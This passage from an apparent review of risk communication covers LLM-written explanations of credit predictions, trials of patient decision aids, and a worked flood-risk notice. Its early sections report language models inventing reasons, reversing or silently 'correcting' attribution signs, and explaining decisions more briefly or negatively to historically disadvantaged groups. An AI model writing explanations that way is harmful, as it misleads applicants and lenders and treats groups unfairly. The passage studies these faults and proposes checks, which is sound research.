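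GPT-4o both made the predictions and explained them, so its narratives weren't translated from a feature attribution. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an accurate account of each input's contribution would have worked better. Marusich and colleagues note, though, that explanations based on the importance of inputs typically don't improve people's decisions either. In their earlier research, information about a prediction's uncertainty did improve decisions.

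Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanation, 48.5% with its answer alone and 47% with its answer and a probability. People who read the explanations did better than the model, which was right 60% of the time, but when it was wrong, they found the right answer less than half the time.

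The type of task probably explains much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text and notice mistakes. Nobody can check a loan prediction this way, because the applicant's file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

Similar cases may be more useful than reasons for a prediction. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes two earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of personal details and one with text. In both, people did better overall when they saw similar examples, but not when the display highlighted the most important inputs. For the loan applicant, this would mean showing a few similar borrowers and whether they repaid. Two or three borrowers could mislead the way a single anecdote does, so a count such as "30 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted" would be safer.

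### Invented reasons

The main objection to narrative explanations is that a language model can write a convincing one that isn't faithful to the prediction. It can invent a cause, devote a whole sentence to a trivial input, or make a puzzling result seem sensible. Such an explanation does harm if it leads readers to trust the prediction more.

Even the example that Martens and colleagues printed contains a mistake. The applicant rents, but in the story the applicant lives in "their own house".

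Cedro and Martens show several explanations of one prediction, in which a model classed a 22-year-old as a good credit risk. On their reading of the attribution, the size of the loan counted most against the applicant, and age counted most in the applicant's favour. One explanation described the applicant's youth as raising the risk, and another described it as reducing the risk. A third came from one of the two methods that scored best on the narrative measures. It suggested that the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability" and treated youth as a drawback that other factors outweighed. This explanation reversed the effects of loan size and age, but a reader without the figures would have no reason to doubt it.

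Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, tested whether language models faithfully report attributions that don't make sense. They reversed the signs of the contributions before giving them to four models, so that, for example, a student's past failures appeared to make passing more likely. The models wrongly restored the original sign in about 15% to 31% of cases. With unaltered tables, they got no more than 4% of signs wrong.

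The restored signs were right only because the researchers had falsified the table. In real use, an unexpected sign may be the most important part of the attribution. If a coding error made a lender's model count long employment against an applicant, the applicant would have good grounds to object, but a story saying that a steady job lowered the risk would hide the error.

### Checking signs, ranks and values

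Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also proposed an automatic check. A second language model reads the narrative and records three things about each input: its rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and any value given for it. A program then compares these with the original table and calculates, for each of the three:

accuracy = number of correct entries ÷ number of entries found

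The check caught all 60 narratives that GPT-4o had written from scrambled tables, and wrongly rejected only 1 of 53 correct ones that the researchers had written. In one comparison of ordinary narratives by the four language models, it found that 96% to 99% of the signs and values were right, but only 82% to 93% of the ranks. The researchers' own narratives had 94% to 97% of the ranks right, but slightly more mistakes in the values than most of the models' narratives.

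*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the same three scores to track how faithful a narrative becomes as a group of language models revises it over several rounds. Using these scores is safer than asking a language model for an overall mark, which can be inconsistent and depend heavily on the wording of the request.

The scores should be interpreted with care. If a narrative about the loan applicant swapped the top two factors, putting low income first and missed payments second, two of the three ranks would be wrong and accuracy would be 33%. A sign is also meaningless unless the outcome is specified, because "+8" could mean 8 points towards default or towards repayment.

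A narrative can pass all three checks and still mislead. Ranks and signs don't show how much each feature changed the prediction, so the phrase "some reassurance" would pass whether long employment lowered the risk by 3 points or by 0.1. The checks also compare the narrative only with the attribution, so they can't detect a poor model or an attribution that describes the model badly.

Above all, these tests can't check the reasons that a language model adds. A reason such as "a sign of trouble keeping up with debts" has no rank, sign or value to compare. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that it would be higher for unreasonable claims. When they edited 47 claims by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. It didn't work reliably on the narratives with reversed signs, probably because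 the models had found plausible-sounding reasons for the false contributions, and such text can be easy to predict.

The simplest remedy is to leave the reasons out. A lender can use a template to give the size of each contribution, without explaining why missed payments matter unless it has separate evidence that they do. The text will read less like a story, but no experiment described here compared the two kinds of text, so there is no good evidence that a story would be easier to understand.

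A lender that prefers narratives should also check whether some groups of people get worse ones. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain refusals and other unwelcome decisions, using 100 cases from each of four datasets on credit, work and education. Some instructions included details such as the person's sex, age or race, some left them out, and some changed one of them. The prediction models hadn't used these details.

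The narratives still differed between groups, for two reasons. The language models made plausible but false statements about certain values, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. When the instructions revealed which group a person belonged to, the models also explained less to people from groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described their cases more negatively. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the personal details removed most of the other differences, but neither step was enough alone. A lender that has tested its prediction model for bias therefore still has to test the explanations.

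## Trials of patient decision aids, and how to build a risk message

Patients often have to decide for themselves, whereas a loan applicant reading an explanation of a refusal is learning about someone else's decision. For example, a person with a raised risk of heart disease may have to decide whether to take a daily pill for years, much like the homeowner deciding about insurance. Medicine also has the most randomised trials of ways to inform people facing such choices.

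### What decision aids achieve

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone choosing between healthcare options, which can include doing nothing. It sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps the person work out which matter most to them. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises health research, combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 adults in its latest review of these aids, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* (2024). The trials covered 71 different decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for cancer.

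People who received an aid scored 11.9 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 than people who received usual care. They were also 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. If 30% of people with usual care judged a risk accurately, about 58% of people with an aid would.

Cochrane rates the evidence for both results as highly certain. It is less sure that aids help people choose the option that fits what matters most to them, because only 21 trials reported this. In those trials, people with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice. This is the closest trial evidence on whether people act suitably. The aids did not increase regret, and using one during a consultation added about a minute and a half.

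The comparison with usual care favours the aids, because usual care could mean general information or nothing. Patients who have read a probability will report it more accurately than patients who never received one. The trials are therefore evidence for giving people organised information, but not for any particular format.

Some trials gave patients an estimate of their own risk, as a flood model does for a house. In *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, the share of patients who accurately perceived their risk of coronary heart disease rose by 33 percentage points after they viewed an aid. The share who could pick out the most effective ways to reduce that risk rose from 54% to 82%. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* describes a trial in which patients reported their ten-year cardiovascular risk most accurately when a clinician gave them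 the aid during the visit, and less accurately when a researcher gave it to them beforehand. A homeowner reading a flood notice alone has no clinician, so the notice may work less well than the medical trials suggest.

### The case for and against patient stories

Many aids include patients' stories. *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the arguments for and against including them, on behalf of the international group that sets standards for decision aids. Stories can hold people's attention and convey what a treatment is like. But nobody checks a patient's story as they would check a statistic, and a story can push people towards one option when the aid is supposed to be neutral.

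An earlier review in the same series, also called *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, covered 13 studies. In all of them, people's judgements or choices differed between aids with and without stories. Knowledge was about the same when the two kinds of aid contained similar information. If a story changes people's choices without adding to their knowledge, it is likely persuading them.

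In one experiment that Shaffer and colleagues reviewed, people read a news report about a woman's severe allergy to an over-the-counter medicine, and over the next two weeks they used the medicine less than they had before. If such reactions are rare, most of these readers cut back on a useful medicine to avoid a very small risk.

Patients disagree about whether stories help. In *Development and user testing of a patient decision aid for cancer patients*, which concerned treatment for anxiety or depression, one participant liked "being able to see yourself through the quotes of another patient", while another said, "I don't think they help at all."

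### Outcome, process and experience stories

Victoria Shaffer and Brian Zikmund-Fisher argue that researchers get conflicting results partly because they treat all patient stories as the same thing. They distinguish stories by content:

- an outcome story tells how a decision turned out (Ruth Dolan didn't buy insurance and had to pay for her own repairs);
- a process story tells how someone decided (she compared the price of a policy with her savings);
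- an experience story tells what something was like (she cooked in the garage for eleven months).

*How narratives influence colorectal cancer screening decision making and uptake* reports that Shaffer and Zikmund-Fisher expect outcome stories to persuade people and advise against using them in decision aids. They think process and experience stories can inform people without steering them.

Shaffer, Hulsey and Zikmund-Fisher (2013), in *The effects of process-focused versus experience-focused narratives*, tested part of this with 300 women. The women imagined they had early-stage breast cancer and chose between having the breast removed and having only the lump removed and then radiation. Those who watched process stories spent longer looking for information. Those who watched experience stories felt better able to imagine the treatments and rated their decisions more favourably.

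The effects were small. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* gives average search times of 5.38 minutes with process stories and 4.92 without, a difference of about 28 seconds. Ratings of how well women could imagine losing a breast were 4.69 with experience stories and 4.46 without. The researchers found no sign that either kind of story biased decisions as outcome stories do, but the experiment had no group that watched outcome stories for comparison.

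It may also matter whether a story is on video or in writing. Shaffer, Owens and Zikmund-Fisher (2013), in *The Effect of Patient Narratives on Information Search*, tracked the eye movements of 56 women using a real breast cancer website. Women whose version included patients' stories on video spent longer reading the rest of the site than those whose version had no stories. When the stories were written transcripts, women spent less time on the rest of the site, perhaps because they were tired of reading. Only 20 women used the written versions, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that a story in a letter will make homeowners read the numbers more carefully.

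In a larger trial, 200 women watched an hour-long video about breast cancer surgery, with or without stories from 12 survivors. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* reports that the stories affected the women's reasons for their choices and how trustworthy and emotional they found the video. But the 2021 review by Shaffer and colleagues lists this trial among those in which stories did not change the treatment people preferred.

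The three categories are useful for planning a message, but real stories often mix them. *In their own words*, which describes the development of a new decision aid on breast radiotherapy, had to classify mixed excerpts by their main emphasis. Ruth Dolan's original story describes an experience, but it is also an argument for buying insurance because it mentions that she had none.

### Choosing a hospital

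A Dutch experiment compared process and experience stories with plain facts. Yılmaz, Timmermans and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects on information use by older versus younger women*, showed 631 women without breast cancer a report card comparing four invented hospitals. An introduction explained the quality measures as plain facts, as one patient's account of how she chose a hospital, or as the same account with her feelings added. Half the versions were text and half were animated videos.

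The style of the introduction made no overall difference on any of 13 measures, including comprehension, memory and uncertainty about the decision. In the text versions, women answered an average of 10.9 of 15 comprehension questions correctly with plain facts, 11.4 with the process story and 11.3 with the experience story. Women aged 65 or over were more satisfied with the experience story than with plain facts, but they didn't understand or remember more. The animations also increased satisfaction, but comprehension was slightly lower than with text.

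These women were not choosing a real hospital, and the stories were longer than the factual version, which may have cancelled out some benefit. Still, a publisher who asked only whether people liked the report card would have chosen the animations without learning that people understood less.

### The international standards

In their 2021 review, Shaffer and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't justify making stories a required part of decision aids, although they disagreed about how valuable stories are. The standards group has since revised its criteria. In *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report that 202 patients, researchers, clinicians and policymakers from 26 countries voted on the changes. The new version has seven criteria that define a decision aid, ten that are essential for avoiding bias and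 54 that are desirable.

Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) list the criteria for patient decision aids in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, and none requires patient stories. An aid must either ask people which benefits and harms matter most to them or describe what the consequences are like to live with. That description doesn't need a named patient. The criteria also favour numbers over words, and pictures that show everyone at risk as well as those affected.

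Voters saw the evidence, but a criterion passed if at least 66% of each group agreed with it. The standards are therefore informed expert judgement, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

### Building the flood notice

Suppose a publisher has written this letter to the owner of the house by the river:

> Your house is in the 100-year flood zone, so flooding is possible. Your neighbour Ruth Dolan had no flood insurance when the river filled her kitchen, and her repairs took eleven months. Don't wait until it's too late. Call today for a quote.

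The phrase "100-year flood zone" should be cut first, because it doesn't tell the owner the chance of a flood during the mortgage. *Foreground:background salience* (Stone, Sieck and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1978 experiment on seat belts. Some people learned that the chance of a disabling injury without a seat belt was 0.00001 per trip, and others that it was 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The two figures are equivalent over about 40,000 trips, or roughly two a day, but the 50-year figure made people more cautious. Chaudhry and colleagues found the same effect with real money. The period should match the decision, so a tenant with a two-year lease needs the two-year figure, which is about 2%.

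Next, the publisher can replace "possible" with "26%, or 26 in 100". Every other figure in the notice should also be out of 100, so that readers can compare them. Clinics often show such counts as icon arrays (also called pictographs). *Development and acceptability of a patient decision aid* describes a recent aid that uses icon arrays to show both benefits and harms to people with a compressed spinal cord in the neck.

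The picture has to show all 100 houses, because a row of only the 26 flooded ones would make the risk look large. Stone and colleagues asked students how much they would pay for a toothpaste that reduced cases of serious gum disease from 30 in 5,000 people to 15. Students who saw one asterisk for each person harmed offered 61 cents more than students who saw pie charts of all 5,000 people. The asterisks made the risk look large by leaving out everyone who stayed healthy.

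A comparison helps readers judge whether 26 is high. To use invented figures, the thirty-year chance might be 6 in 100 for houses on the hill (0.2% a year) and 60 in 100 for houses at the water's edge (3% a year). The notice should give both, because giving only one would make 26 look either large or small. Freeman and colleagues recommended this kind of comparison for COVID-19 risks, but no trial has shown that it improves decisions.

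The letter also gives no cause. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether causal explanations improve people's estimates, but an owner who is told about the bridge will know when the estimate would need revising. The notice should add that the model's estimate already accounts for the low ground, so that readers don't count it twice.

The notice can still use Ruth Dolan's flood to describe what a flood is like, without mentioning her name or her lack of insurance. It can add that some floods reach only the garden, to avoid implying that hers was typical. It should also give the number of houses that stay dry, 74 in 100. Stacey and colleagues recommend presenting probabilities in both positive and negative terms, which makes sense because people choose differently depending on whether they see only the lives saved or only the deaths.

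The notice can show uncertainty by giving the range of 14 to 45 in 100. The standards group has moved this item from essential to desirable, but here the range could change the decision. A $50,000 flood costs an average of $250 a year at the bottom of the range and $1,000 at the top, so insurance at $600 a year could cost much more than the average loss or much less.

Finally, the letter offers only one thing to do, and the company that sent it would profit. A decision aid has to list the options, including doing nothing where that is relevant, and report who paid for it. The finished notice could read:

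> Your house has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in the next 30 years. Out of 100 houses with the same risk, we expect 26 to flood and 74 to stay dry. In any one year, we expect 1 in 100 to flood. A flood is unlikely, but likely enough to plan for.
>
> *(Picture: 100 small houses, 26 of them coloured.)*
>
> Over the same 30 years, we expect about 6 in 100 houses on the hill to flood, and about 60 in 100 at the water's edge.
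>
> The main danger is warm rain falling on snow. The river then rises faster than the water can pass under the road bridge, and spreads across the low ground to your house. Our estimate allows for the height of your house and assumes that the bridge stays as it is.
>
> Some floods would reach only your garden, but others would be worse. In 2016, one house on your street had two feet of water in the kitchen, and repairs took eleven months.
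>
> Our river records are short, so 26 in 100 is a best estimate. The true figure could be anywhere from 14 to 45.
>
> You could buy flood insurance, raise your electrical sockets, plan where to move your car, or do nothing. If a flood would cost you $50,000, your average loss would be about $500 a year. Insurance that costs more may still suit you if you couldn't afford the repairs.
>
> The county flood agency paid for this notice. It does not sell insurance.

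| Part of the message | Letter | Finished notice | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | "100-year flood zone" | 30 years, then one year | Randomised experiments, some with real money |
| Size of the risk | "Possible" | 26%, 26 in 100 and a picture | Randomised experiments; trials of whole decision aids |
| Comparison | None | Houses on the hill and at the water's edge | Interviews and expert judgement |
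| Cause | None | Rain, snow and the bridge | Mixed experiments and expert judgement |
| What a flood is like | One uninsured neighbour's loss | Mild and severe floods | Small experiments and expert judgement |
| No flood | None | 74 in 100 | Experiments on wording; expert judgement |
| Uncertainty | None | 14 to 45 in 100 | Experiments with weather forecasts; expert judgement |
| What to do | Buy insurance | Several options, including nothing | Trials of whole decision aids; expert judgement |

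The phrase "likely enough to plan for" is the agency's own judgement. Voters on the new standards rejected a proposed criterion that supported evaluative labels, which tell readers how good or bad a number is.

Nobody has tested the whole notice, and combining parts that work separately doesn't guarantee a good result. The notice is also several times longer than the letter, so the 30-year figure and the number of dry houses come first because some people won't finish it.

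### Testing the notice on readers

*Risk and uncertainty communication*, a review of ways to present statistical risks, advises communicators to be clear about their objectives and work closely with their audience. The agency could begin by asking a dozen homeowners, including some who struggle with numbers, to read the notice and explain it in their own words. This could reveal misreadings that a survey might miss, such as thinking that 26% of the house will be under water. Stacey and colleagues also recommend checking that people who haven't made up their minds find the information balanced.

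A randomised test could then compare the letter, the finished notice, and the notice without the sentence about the flooded kitchen. The agency should ask readers how many of 100 similar houses will flood, how risky the house seems, and whether they would buy insurance at $300 a year and at $2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers to the first question from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 readers for each version. Asking again a month later would show what readers remember.

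The most useful addition would be to vary the risk, so that some readers of each version see an estimate of 6 in 100 and others see 60 in 100. Readers who see the higher estimate should be more worried and more willing to pay for insurance. If the sentence about the kitchen raises worry equally in both groups, it may only be showing readers how bad a flood is. If it shrinks the difference between the groups' responses, it is distracting readers from the number, and the agency should remove it.
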